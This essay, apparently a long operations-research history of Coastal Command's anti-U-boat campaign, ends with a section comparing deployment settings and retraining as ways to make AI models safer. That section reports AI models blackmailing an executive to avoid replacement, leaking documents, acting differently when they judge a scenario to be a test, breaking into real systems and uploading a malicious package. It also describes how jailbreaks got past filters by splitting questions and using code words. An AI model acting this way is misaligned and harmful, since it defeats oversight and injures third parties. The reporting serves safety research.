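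Within weeks he had changed his mind, for reasons the record does not give, and drafted a request to Washington for 72 aircraft. He now wrote that the Bay was the trunk of the U-boat threat, and that the branches would wither if the Allies struck it hard enough. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, two American squadrons with radar-equipped B-24 bombers had already served there, moving to England in November 1942 and leaving for Morocco the following March. On 1 May the American chiefs of staff replied that they had no aircraft to spare, and substantial reinforcements did not arrive until October.

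Slessor began continuous patrols on 13 April with the 131 aircraft he had. By late May he told the committee that events had confirmed Raushenbush's calculations. He later praised "strategy by slide-rule" in his foreword to Waddington's history, but the Naval Submarine League quotes him as writing that scientists "must stick to their lasts".

### Three months of fighting on the surface

On 27 April 1943 Dönitz told his boats to stay submerged at night, surface by day to recharge their batteries, and fight any aircraft that surprised them. U-boats had recently shot down two aircraft and driven off a third, which was weak evidence for such a dangerous order. In June he had them cross the bay in groups of three to five, because they could combine their guns and one aircraft carried only enough depth charges for one boat. The British responded by flying in loose formation, so that a crew that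 found a group could call in other aircraft.

Weapons and Warfare counts 26 U-boats sunk and 17 damaged in 97 days. McCue's list has 29 sunk from May to the end of August, including one Italian submarine. A U-boat's risk of being sunk on a crossing rose about tenfold from the previous three months. Crews found U-boats only about a third faster, but 10 per cent of sightings led to a sinking, up from 2.4 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from attacking boats that stayed on the surface, where they were much easier targets.

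McCue puts British losses to enemy action over the two years at about 50 aircraft in 9,000 sorties, and says that accidents destroyed many more.

At the beginning of August Dönitz recalled some boats that had just sailed and delayed others. Boats that still crossed kept to Spanish waters, stayed submerged as long as they could and surfaced only at night. From August to December crossings averaged about 111 hours, compared with 63 in the spring of 1942. Sinkings fell from 13 in July to five in August, two in September and none in October, although aircrews flew about as much as before.

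The Germans introduced Naxos that autumn. American estimates based on earlier results suggested that crews should have made 149 sightings while it was in use, but they made 46, or 31 per cent of that number. Koopman's formula predicts 32 per cent. This is better evidence for the formula than the fall after Metox, though the ranges McCue put into it were rough.

Naxos both helped and hindered the crews who used it. McCue calculates that on each crossing it would have given about three warnings of aircraft that had not detected the boat, and that only about one warning in eight would have been of an aircraft that had. A crash dive used as much battery power as half an hour on the surface could restore, so a captain who dived at every warning had to spend more time exposed on the surface.

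### How long each advantage lasted

In late 1943 wartime analysts underestimated the number of U-boats in the Bay because they did not know how slowly the boats were now crossing. For August they assumed an average of 1.5 boats, while Dönitz's diary gives 5.5. Between August and December the error made aircrews appear to sweep nearly three times as much sea per hour as they did.

McCue also checked whether the seasons could explain the rises and falls. The British tended to introduce new equipment in spring and the Germans in autumn, so changes in day length alone might have produced the pattern. He removed the yearly cycle in two ways, and the rate still rose after British changes and fell after German ones. Day length explained only 14 per cent of the variation.

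McCue then estimated how the rate responded, on average, to a single innovation. The innovation took effect at once, but the gain disappeared within about two months, and the rate then rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts. Results up to four months apart were weakly related, which suggests that the contest changed character about every five months. The quick loss of an advantage is plausible, but the later swings are much less certain because McCue traced them over two years using about two years of data and only two new British radars.

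The German order to submerge lasted better than the average German innovation, although it needed no new equipment.

### Other ways the campaign could have gone

To find out what the patrols meant for shipping, McCue built a model that moves U-boats month by month between the Atlantic, the Bay and the French ports. Repairs limit how many can sail. If *B* boats are in port and the yards can repair at most 40 a month, the number that leave is

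$$L=40\left(1-e^{-B/40}\right)$$

With 100 boats in port, about 37 leave each month, so a boat waits nearly three months. Sinking a boat on its way home was therefore a smaller loss to Dönitz than it seemed, because the boat would have joined a long queue in port.

With the real history as input, the model gives just over 1,700 merchant ships sunk from January 1942 to January 1944, compared with about 1,650 in reality. McCue then changed one condition at a time.

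| Change | Effect on merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|
| No tanker U-boats to refuel others at sea | −484 |
| U-boats always submerge as much as possible | −139 |
| Naxos works from April 1943 | +7 |
| No Bay patrols, but U-boats still submerge | +26 |
| Patrols as in reality, but U-boats always cross on the surface | +115 |
| No Bay patrols, and U-boats cross on the surface | +145 |
| Twice as many tanker U-boats | +347 |

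(McCue prints 39 for the second change, but his totals differ by 139.)

By this estimate the patrols saved 145 ships, 26 by sinking U-boats and 119, about four-fifths, by making the boats cross slowly. The order to cross submerged gave the U-boats the best protection, but it also did the most to protect Allied shipping. In the model, Dönitz would have sunk more ships by accepting the losses of a surfaced crossing, although the model leaves out the effect of those losses on his crews' experience and morale.

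The agreement with the real total is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because about 80 per cent of the ships in the total were sailing alone, and for those McCue fitted a curve to the actual losses. The model also assumes that a U-boat attacking a convoy sinks the same number of ships with or without escorts. It therefore gives the implausible result that removing every convoy escort would have led to the loss of only 80 more ships, and it cannot be used to judge whether Bay patrols were worth more than escorts.

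### Whether the patrols repaid their cost

McCue estimates that each hour flown took 33 man-hours of work, or about 78,000 man-hours for each of the 44 U-boats sunk up to January 1944. Building a U-boat took between 250,000 and 800,000. He leaves out the labor of building aircraft on the ground that few crashed, which seems inconsistent with his own account of the losses. Walton's figure of at least 55,000 man-hours per attack would also bring the two sides' labor much closer. At five attacks per sinking, it implies at least 275,000 man-hours for each U-boat sunk, which is near the low end of the range for building one.

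The case for the patrols is stronger when measured in ships saved. On McCue's figures, the flying took about 24,000 man-hours for each ship saved, or a year's work for about 12 people. One ship's cargo could supply a division of 10,000 men for ten days. The patrols were therefore very probably worth flying, but they saved only about 1½ ships per 100 sorties, well below Morse and Kimball's estimate for flights to threatened convoys.

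Codebreaking makes it harder to say what the patrols achieved by themselves. From June 1943 the Americans used decrypted signals to hunt the tanker U-boats. Each tanker cruise had allowed about ten boats to stay out for another month, saving 20 crossings of the Bay. With the tankers gone, boats went home sooner and lost a larger share of each cruise to the slow crossing. McCue's model reproduces much of the fall in U-boats at sea that August from these two causes alone. The patrols and the tanker sinkings made each other more effective, so adding separate estimates of their effects would count some ships twice.

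Decrypts may also have told aircraft where to search. McCue suspects this for January 1942, when crews made five sightings in only 350 hours, and suggests that someone inflated the traffic figures to hide the use of decrypts from the analysts. Chance is a simpler explanation. At the average rate of the next three months, crews would have made about three sightings in that time, with about a one-in-six chance of five or more. In late 1943 the British could read the signals used in the Bay with little delay, yet crews were finding very few U-boats, so decrypts evidently could not make up for boats that stayed under water.

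### The value of a temporary advantage

The American physicist Herbert York gave the name "fallacy of the last move" to the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. McCue describes the opposite mistake, which is to reject an innovation because the enemy will eventually counter it. A side that gains *g* a month from an innovation for *T* months, at a cost *c*, comes out ahead if

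$$gT>c$$

An advantage that lasts only a few months can easily be worthwhile if it requires few resources. Metox, the U-boats' radar warning receiver, was an existing French design, and for four months after it came into use, aircrews found U-boats at only a quarter of the previous rate.

Submerging in August protected the remaining U-boats but did not reverse the earlier losses. Between May and July 1943, 24 boats were sunk, compared with the two or three that would have been sunk at the loss rate of early 1943.

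The value of a temporary advantage depends on how the enemy responds to it. In McCue's model, the Allies would have lost only seven more ships if the Germans had had a working Naxos in April 1943, so keeping the radar undetectable until October saved few ships by itself. But the night attacks with searchlight and radar had helped persuade Dönitz to have his boats surface in daylight, a policy he kept for three months.

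## Comparing new equipment with better use of existing equipment

Blackett complained that scientists had put too much effort into new devices and "too little in the proper use of what we have got". Baxter quotes the remark but adds that Blackett had also pushed for the new explosive Torpex. Early in 1942 Blackett wrote that someone ought to press the Air Ministry "again and again" to release some of its Torpex.

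Both positions make sense if the question is what to work on next. Radar surely did more than white paint to defeat the U-boats, but a commander in 1941 needed to know how much each would gain for its cost, and how soon. If an improvement saves *g* ships a month, takes *d* months to arrive and costs *c*, its return over a campaign of *T* months is

$$\text{return}=\frac{g\,(T-d)}{c}$$

Suppose a new device will save three ships a month but takes a year to arrive, while a new tactic will save one ship a month and takes a month to introduce. Over 15 months the device saves nine ships and the tactic 14. Over two years the device saves 36 and the tactic 23.

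### How long the changes took

Some of the wartime changes, such as larger convoys, wider stick spacing and planned flying, needed no new equipment, and white paint needed almost none. Others combined new and existing equipment. The 25-foot depth setting needed a new firing pistol, Torpex went into an existing depth charge, and the Leigh Light let crews use their existing radar for night attacks.

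| Change | Kind | Period measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convoys | Change of use | Analysis of losses to new orders | A few months |
| Torpex depth charge | Mixture | Coastal Command's request to first deliveries | 7 months |
| 25-foot depth setting | Mixture | Williams's recommendation to general use | About a year |
| Leigh Light | Mixture | Leigh's first work on the problem to night patrols | About 20 months |
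| Mark III bombsight | New equipment | The ORS's first look at it to wide use | About 2 years |
| Centimetric radar | New equipment | Invention of the strapped magnetron, the valve behind it, to use in the Bay | Nearly 3 years |

The delays are only roughly comparable, because they are measured from different stages of development. The table also leaves out equipment that disappointed, such as the 600-pound anti-submarine bomb. Joubert asked for this bigger bomb a month before his first Torpex depth charges arrived. According to Baxter, Coastal Command had dropped 97 of the bombs in 28 attacks by the end of the war, compared with 5,790 Torpex depth charges in 1,170 attacks.

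The scientists were not especially good at picking equipment either. According to the Air Ministry, the ORS worked hard on a low-level bombsight that failed because it allowed for only one preset height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. In 1941 the ORS was pessimistic about the Mark III sight, which became the only successful visual sight for low-level attacks.

### Four factors multiplied together

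The number of U-boats that aircraft sink is the product of four factors:

$$\text{sinkings}=\text{flying hours}\times\frac{\text{sightings}}{\text{flying hours}}\times\frac{\text{attacks}}{\text{sightings}}\times\frac{\text{sinkings}}{\text{attacks}}$$

This is true by definition, because everything except sinkings cancels out. It is useful because gains in different factors multiply. The example below combines three gains that the ORS found or predicted separately: 61 per cent more flying in No. 502 Squadron, 30 per cent more sightings with white paint, and a rise in lethality from 19 to 26 per cent with wider stick spacing. It starts from 10,000 flying hours, one attack every 500 hours and the 7 per cent lethality of late 1942, and assumes that half of all sightings lead to an attack.

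| | Before | Gain | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 10,000 | 61% | 16,100 |
| Sightings | 40 | 30% per hour | 84 |
| Attacks | 20 | None per sighting | 42 |
| Lethality | 7% | 37% | 9.6% |
| U-boats sunk | 1.4 | | 4.0 |

Together, these three moderate gains would nearly triple the number of sinkings, but this estimate is only illustrative. The gain in flying came from one squadron's best three months, the 30 per cent gain was predicted from a distance test in poor conditions, and the gain from spacing was calculated. If each gain were half as large in practice, sinkings would rise by about 80 per cent instead of 190 per cent.

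Multiplying the factors also assumes that improving one does not change the others. McCue found little correlation in the Bay of Biscay between how well crews found U-boats and how often a sighting led to a sinking, which gives the assumption some support. The assumption is much less safe when two changes affect the same factor. Correcting the aim and widening the stick both raised lethality, but once crews aimed correctly, the wider stick helped only in attacks along the boat's length.

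McCue's monthly data for the Bay allow the same calculation with real figures. They do not include the number of attacks, so the table combines the last two factors.

| Bay of Biscay | May–September 1942 | May–July 1943 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying hours a month | 2,930 | 6,650 | 2.3 times |
| Sightings per 1,000 hours | 9.4 | 12.0 | 1.3 times |
| Sinkings per 100 sightings | 2.2 | 10.0 | 4.6 times |
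| U-boats sunk a month | 0.6 | 8 | 13 times |

Sinkings per sighting increased the most, though the 1942 figure is based on only three sinkings. Better depth charges and aiming contributed to the increase, as did Dönitz's order that U-boats stay on the surface and fight. Extra flying more than doubled the number of sinkings, and changes in method alone could not have provided all of that flying.

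### The labour behind one attack

Baxter gives one attack per 500 flying hours as typical. At McCue's figure of 33 man-hours per flying hour, an attack took about 16,500 man-hours. Walton's estimate is more than three times as high, at least 55,000, perhaps because it counts more of the ground staff. By either estimate, nearly all the work was done before the attack began. A two-minute attack run by a crew of eight took about a quarter of a man-hour, but bad aim during the run wasted all the earlier work.

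In the second half of 1942 Coastal Command made about 214 attacks. To sink 37 per cent more U-boats just by flying more, it would have needed about 79 more attacks, which would have taken an estimated 1.3 million to 4.3 million man-hours. The ORS calculated that crews could get the same gain by releasing their depth charges at longer intervals.

Practice also had to improve results only slightly to justify the flying time it took. If the Command gave a tenth of its flying hours to practice, it would make a tenth fewer attacks, and an 11 per cent rise in lethality would make up for the loss. The number of sound attacks was 33 per cent higher among bomb aimers who had practised more, although keener crews may account for some of the difference.

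The high cost of an attack does not by itself make the last two minutes the best thing to improve. A 10 per cent gain in sightings per hour produces just as many extra sinkings as a 10 per cent gain in lethality. Lethality simply had much more room to rise. According to the Air Ministry, Williams's report of March 1942 showed that even in 1941 aircraft had attacked each U-boat about four times a year on average. If each attack has a chance *p* of sinking the boat, the chance that it is sunk within the year is

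$$1-(1-p)^4$$

A U-boat attacked from the air four times a year would have about a 10 per cent chance of being sunk that year if 2.5 per cent of attacks were lethal, and a 59 per cent chance if 20 per cent were. Aircraft were already reaching U-boats often enough to do serious damage, but nearly all of their attacks failed.

### Why there was so much to correct

Many of the faults came from settings and rules made for some other purpose. Coastal Command's black aircraft had paint meant for night bombers, and its first convoy patrols circled close to the ships because warships did. Other rules rested on untested assumptions, such as the crews' belief that they missed by only 20 yards. Such faults could last for years because a single crew rarely made enough attacks to notice them.

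Once a fault in the use of existing equipment was found, the Command could correct it without waiting for new equipment to be made. When the ORS reviewed navigation at the end of 1942, it recommended better instruments and radio aids, some of which took many months to arrive because of production difficulties and competing claims. By contrast, photographs showed within months that the order to aim at the conning tower had worked, so the Command could start on the next aiming error.

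Gains of this kind run out, however. Crews could correct a 60-yard error in their aiming point only once.

New equipment also needed operational study. In his 1941 memorandum, Blackett argued that the first few months of a new device's service should count as an extension of its trials, because such devices reached crews almost untested.

### Where existing equipment could not do the job

McCue points out that when a measure is the product of several factors, it is zero if any one of them is zero. Better use of existing equipment can double a factor that is above zero, but it cannot help an aircraft that is unable to reach the U-boats.

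The first ORS reports on convoys found that U-boats had sunk far more ships over 300 miles out than within the range of regular air cover. Better paint and aiming made no difference in the mid-Atlantic until very-long-range aircraft, mainly Liberators, could patrol it. Hendrie describes how a Canadian squadron closed the gap south of Greenland by flying Liberators back and forth between Iceland and Newfoundland.

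Long-range aircraft were an excellent use of labour if commanders sent them to the right convoys. The ORS estimated that one aircraft saved 16 ships in 40 sorties. If each sortie lasted 15 hours and each hour flown required 33 man-hours, that is about 1,200 man-hours for each ship saved, compared with about 24,000 for the Bay patrols. Neither figure includes the labour of building the aircraft. The Liberator was new equipment for Coastal Command, but for the Allies as a whole, sending one to protect convoys instead of bombing Germany meant using existing equipment differently.

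Escort carriers were another way to get aircraft into the gap, but there is less evidence of their effect. At convoy HG 76, for example, the carrier's contribution is hard to separate from that of Walker's escort group.

Centimetric radar could detect a surfaced U-boat at four miles or more, day or night. The area that crews effectively swept per hour in the Bay of Biscay doubled when it arrived, though the days were also getting longer. The choice between existing models also mattered. The Air Ministry reports that the American ASV Mark V was about 60 per cent better than the British Mark III.

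Escorts used direction-finding sets to exploit the wolf packs' dependence on radio. When a U-boat sent a sighting report, the set gave the U-boat's bearing, so an escort could go after it before the pack assembled. Baxter includes these sets among the causes of the Allied recovery in 1943 but does not estimate how much they contributed.

Depth charges rarely sank a U-boat that had already dived, but the homing torpedo made such attacks worthwhile. The torpedo, which the Allies called the Mark 24 mine, steered towards the boat's noise. In one of its first successes, on 24 June 1943, an American Catalina attacked U-200 with depth charges and then sank it with the torpedo.

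### Torpex or the depth setting?

Torpex is harder to judge, because depth charges could sink U-boats without it. Baxter argues that Coastal Command's attacks were ineffective until the Torpex depth charge arrived in 1942. Slessor later called it his squadrons' "decisive weapon", but added that the depth setting and spacing had to be right and, above all, that crews had to be well trained and accurate. Joubert thought the new depth setting had probably helped at least as much as Torpex.

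The argument has no single answer, because the value of each change depended on the other. The table is based on the earlier example of a surfaced boat with its keel at 15 feet, and on the assumption that Torpex increases the lethal radius from 15 feet to 18. Its figures are the distances to one side of the keel within which an exploding charge is lethal.

| Depth of explosion | Old explosive | Torpex |
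|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | None | None |
| 32 feet | None | 6 feet |
| 25 feet | 11 feet | 15 feet |

Changing the depth setting from 100 feet to 25 gains 11 feet, and then adding Torpex gains another 4. If Torpex is added first, it gains nothing, and changing the setting gains all 15 feet. If the pistol actually fires at 32 feet, as one type did, neither change achieves anything without the other. Joubert's view fits most of these cases, but Baxter's is much easier to defend if the early pistols fired too deep.

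Torpex was also scarce. Early in 1942 the Navy could spare enough for only about 260 aircraft depth charges a month, roughly what Coastal Command used, so none was left to build up stocks. Bomber Command wanted its scarce ingredient, RDX, for its own bombs. The Air Ministry expected no substantial increase in supply for at least a year, because increasing production required a special plant.

### The Schnorkel

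Until 1944, aircraft succeeded because U-boats had to surface. For the Normandy landings, the ORS helped plan patrols that covered the whole approach to the Channel and passed over every point in it every half hour. This was a sensible way to catch boats on the surface, but after the first week almost all the U-boats that aircraft found had Schnorkels, which let them recharge their batteries without surfacing.

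On 21 June 1944 the ORS estimated that aircraft looking for a Schnorkel effectively searched a strip only about 0.3 miles wide. In the Bay a year earlier the strip had been about 2 miles wide, even with submerged boats counted. Crews would therefore have needed nearly seven times as many flying hours to find the same number of boats. Repeating all the gains in the earlier illustration would have made up less than half of that loss.

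Radar's average detection range for a Schnorkel was a third of that for a surfaced boat, but this average includes only the Schnorkels that operators noticed. McCue, using American wartime estimates that allow for service conditions, gives centimetric radar a range of 5 miles against a surfaced boat and 0.05 miles against a Schnorkel. He gives lookouts ranges of 5 miles and 0.3 miles. Lookouts were therefore better than radar at finding Schnorkels, though neither did it well.

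The ORS still looked for ways to use the Command's existing equipment. A Schnorkel sometimes gave off a visible cloud of exhaust, especially in cold weather, so the section worked out when crews could expect to see this exhaust. Engineers also tried filters to remove the radar clutter caused by waves. The filters broke the clutter into small blips that looked much like a Schnorkel, so they helped little in searches.

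The new sonobuoy, a floating microphone that radioed underwater sounds to an aircraft, could detect a submerged U-boat, and the new homing torpedo could attack it. The Air Ministry later judged that the sonobuoy had entered service too early and that expectations of it had been too optimistic. The first two known sinkings using both devices came in late March 1945, about six weeks before the war in Europe ended. By then the ORS thought the devices would work better around convoys than on transit routes, because a U-boat had to move fast to attack, which made it noisy.

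Changed tactics could not restore the aircraft's success, and the new devices arrived too late to restore much of it. Shipping losses stayed low mainly because the Schnorkel boats were so slow.

### Repairs, tankers and broken codes

Under the heading "The Dominance of the Mundane", McCue concludes that repairs, refuelling and time spent under water affected the campaign much more than electronic devices did. Some of the strongest evidence comes from runs of his model of the U-boat fleet.

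| Change to the German campaign | Kind | Effect on merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tanker U-boats | More equipment for a routine task | +347 |
| Type XXI submarines throughout | New equipment | +254 |
| Twice the repair capacity | More yards and workers | +156 |
| Naxos receiver from April 1943 | New equipment, earlier | +7 |
| No cooperation in searching for convoys | Change of use | −156 |

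McCue's conclusion is well supported for the radar receiver but less so for the Type XXI, a submarine built for high speed under water. Germany took delivery of 119 Type XXIs, but only a few went to sea before the end of the war. The model probably overstates the Type XXI's effectiveness because it assumes that the boats were lost only through accidents.

The table also shows that some "mundane" changes required new equipment. The Germans had to build the tankers, and they could not easily expand shipyards in occupied France. The effect of U-boats searching together is a better argument for changed methods, because it came from radio reports and central control.

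Codebreaking is the main alternative to explanations based on tactics or equipment. McCue calls it the most important Allied aid to the Bay search. He argues that it helped the Allies sink the U-boats' tankers, which forced U-boats to make more of the crossing on the surface to save time. Baxter notes that the Allies lost access to the U-boats' signals for most of 1942 and could no longer route convoys reliably around the packs. The Allies lost 1,662 ships that year, although many of them were sailing alone off America.

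Being able to read U-boat signals again was not enough to protect convoys either. In mid-March 1943, 40 U-boats sank 22 ships from two convoys and lost only one boat. German codebreakers had read the convoys' own signals, and Dönitz had placed his packs across their path.

Later in the war, American shipyards more than replaced the ships lost, so the U-boats would have had to sink many more just to keep the merchant fleet from growing. New aircraft and escorts also directly increased the amount of flying and protection. A study of how crews aimed could not measure these effects, because it took the number of aircraft as given.

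### Why the answers differ

Attack photographs can be used to measure how lethal attacks were, but not whether sinking a U-boat saved any ships. A squadron trial shows what a unit can do when it is closely watched, while a campaign model depends on assumptions about how the enemy would have behaved. Historians who compare whole years see the combined effect of all the changes and have to estimate how much each one contributed.

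Dividing the credit for sinkings among separate improvements is misleading because their effects multiply. Suppose better aircraft, better intelligence and better aiming each double the number of U-boats sunk, together raising it from one a month to eight. If any one of them were missing, the number would be four. A historian could therefore truthfully credit each improvement with half the sinkings, but the three shares would add up to 150 per cent.

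## Deployment settings and retraining as ways to make AI models safer

Companies that run AI models face a choice similar to the one between a new depth setting and a new explosive for depth charges. A language model is a program that writes text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Retraining changes these weights through further training. Deployment configuration is everything people can set without changing the weights, such as the model's instructions and permissions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the actions that need a person's approval.

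If a model behaves badly, its developer can change its deployment settings or its weights. The Atlantic record suggests trying the settings first, but this is only an analogy and needs testing against evidence about AI. Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School (2025) come close to this analogy, since they look at AI from the viewpoint of operations analysis and cite Blackett and Morse, but their subject is the rush to adopt AI.

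### Speed, cost, reversibility and reach

| | Deployment configuration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for an instruction, much longer for a filter that needs training | Usually days to months, with testing |
| Cost | Almost nothing for an instruction; a filter uses computing power in every conversation | Mostly paid at the start |
| Reversibility | Easy to restore, unless the model has already acted | Easy if the developer runs the model and has kept the old weights |
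| Reach | Only where the operator applies it | Every copy of the new weights |

Many filters are themselves trained models, which blurs the distinction between deployment settings and retraining. They count as deployment settings here because they don't change the weights of the model they guard. A filter is more like the 25-foot depth-charge pistol than white aircraft paint, because it has to be built before it can be used.

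Restoring an old setting is harder when the model is an agent, which acts by itself over many steps. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance, because an agent may have changed its stored memory or written to outside systems. Some of those effects are permanent, even if the old settings are restored.

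### Forbidding blackmail

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, tested whether plain instructions could prevent serious misconduct. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had opposite goals. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop him.

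Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. After the researchers added three prohibitions to its instructions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, the rate fell to 37 per cent. In a similar scenario about leaking secret documents to a competitor, the prohibitions reduced leaks from 96 per cent to 75 per cent. With 100 runs in each group, both drops are too large to be due to chance, but an employer would be unlikely to accept either of the remaining failure rates.

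Changing the model's goal seemed to work better than forbidding the harmful behaviour. In another version of the leak scenario, with no threat of replacement, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals. It leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, 57 per cent when it was American interests and 2 per cent when it was to put ethical principles first. When they removed both the conflict of goals and the threat, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once in 100 runs. The original instructions had therefore helped to cause the blackmail and leaks.

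The scenarios were deliberately extreme, and a model might behave differently outside a test. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it judged the scenario to be real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it judged it to be a test. A low rate of misconduct may therefore mean only that the model has recognised the test.

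### Retraining against the same weakness

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem by retraining the model. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs. They first retrained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent.

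Results were much better when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. Misconduct then fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with roughly three times as much data. A very different set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, did equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers made a large difference. Claude had rewritten each answer before training to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and misconduct was 19 per cent without that step.

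Retraining thus removed between about a seventh and nearly all of the misconduct, depending on the examples used. The prohibitions had removed 61 per cent of blackmail and 22 per cent of leaks. These figures can't show which method is more effective, because they come from different models and partly different scenarios. The comparison also favours retraining, since Kutasov and colleagues refined their data through many versions, while the test of instructions used three simple prohibitions.

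Retraining a model on scenarios much like the test can make the test unreliable, a problem that a weapons trial does not have. When Kutasov and colleagues did this, the test score improved but results on a broader set of checks did not. That leaves the developer with a model that is hardly safer and a test that can no longer show this. Progress on the blackmail scenarios also did not end the wider problem. Later case studies from Anthropic describe frontier models altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human to act for them.

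### Filters and retraining against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for most questions on a dangerous subject, such as making chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one filter on what users sent to a Claude model and another on what it wrote. They trained the filters on artificial examples made from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

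They first offered up to $15,000 to people who could break a prototype. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was more practical. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with filters, compared with 14 per cent without them. The filters caused it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and use 23.7 per cent more computing power.

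*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past these filters. They hid a harmful question in pieces inside a long computer program, or told the model to use harmless code words in its answer. These methods worked because each filter saw only part of the exchange. Such disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32.3 per cent.

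Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries, and two in the new one in 226,000. That halves the rate, but Blackett warned about relying on counts this small. If the two systems were equally good, the new one would still do at least this well about one time in four. Testers found five serious weaknesses in the next version in 569,000 queries. If neither new version were better than the old system, their combined results would be at least this good about one time in 13, though the testers' questions and rewards had also changed by then.

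The savings are clearer. In the latest system, a filter that needs very little computing power checks every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a better filter. The first filter uses signals that the model already computes while writing its answer, which is the closest AI comes to making better use of existing equipment. The system flags 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or about 500 conversations in a million instead of 3,800. It needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single filter, which used about 50 per cent more than the original pair. If the original pair added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run a model, the latest system adds about 0.9 per cent.

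If each conversation costs one cent, a million dollars would pay for the original filters on about 420 million conversations, or the latest filters on about 11 billion. A million-dollar retraining run that gave the same protection would be cheaper only above those numbers.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, instead retrained two small, publicly available Llama models to resist jailbreaks. They used the prompts that most often got harmful answers, paired with safe answers the models had written themselves.

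| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed, before | Jailbreaks that succeed, after | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of filters, Claude | 86% | Under 5% | 0.38% more of ordinary traffic refused |
| Retraining on hard jailbreaks, Llama | 11.5% and 20.1% | 1–3% | Refusals of requests that resemble jailbreaks rise from 14–22% to 74–94% |
| The same, with harmless examples mixed in | 11.5% and 20.1% | 2–6 points higher than in the row above | Refusals of such requests are 30–72% |

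(For the filters, the table counts every attempt that the model did not refuse as a success.)

The retrained models seem to have learned, in part, to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. How much this would annoy users depends on how often their harmless requests look like jailbreaks. If refusals of these lookalikes rise from 18 per cent to 84, and one harmless request in 100 is a lookalike, the model refuses an extra 0.66 per cent of harmless traffic, which is worse than the original filters. If one in 1,000 is a lookalike, the extra is 0.07 per cent. The success rates of the filters and the retrained models were measured on different attacks, so the table cannot be used to rank the two methods.

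### A wrong setting and a reckless model

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closest to testing both deployment settings and retraining on one model. An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and in four incidents they got into real systems.

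In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation, but separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems.

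The researchers then replayed the transcript from points near the harmful actions, changing one thing at a time. Without a reminder of which systems were in bounds, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40 per cent after three turns. The original run lasted about 1,880 actions, so a single instruction at the start would probably have had little effect by the end. Repeating the reminder automatically would take almost no effort.

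Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It knew the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

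More evidence that the situation was real did not help, because the model was not mistaken about that. An operator needs to know what a model has misunderstood before choosing an instruction, just as Williams had to find out where U-boats were when the charges exploded before he could choose a depth. A third model needed an instruction that allowed it to stop. Its original target had shut down, and it went looking for others. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where it discovered the shutdown and told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time.

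Anthropic also tested retraining on Mythos 5. It took a copy saved midway through training and trained it further with more exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. An AI grader scored how far each version twisted evidence to justify carrying on, from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged 5.2 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The version with the extra exercises averaged 2.8, roughly twice the released model's improvement over the saved copy.

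Anthropic had some of these exercises ready when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released version. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic later concluded that the exercises probably did not cause these problems, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake. The case shows that suspected side effects can keep safety training out of a released model.

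The two experiments measured different things, so it is unclear how many of the replays the retrained version alone would have stopped. They do show that deployment settings and retraining could each have helped. Correct isolation from the internet would have helped even more, since Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. But an operator cannot always switch off a dangerous permission. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

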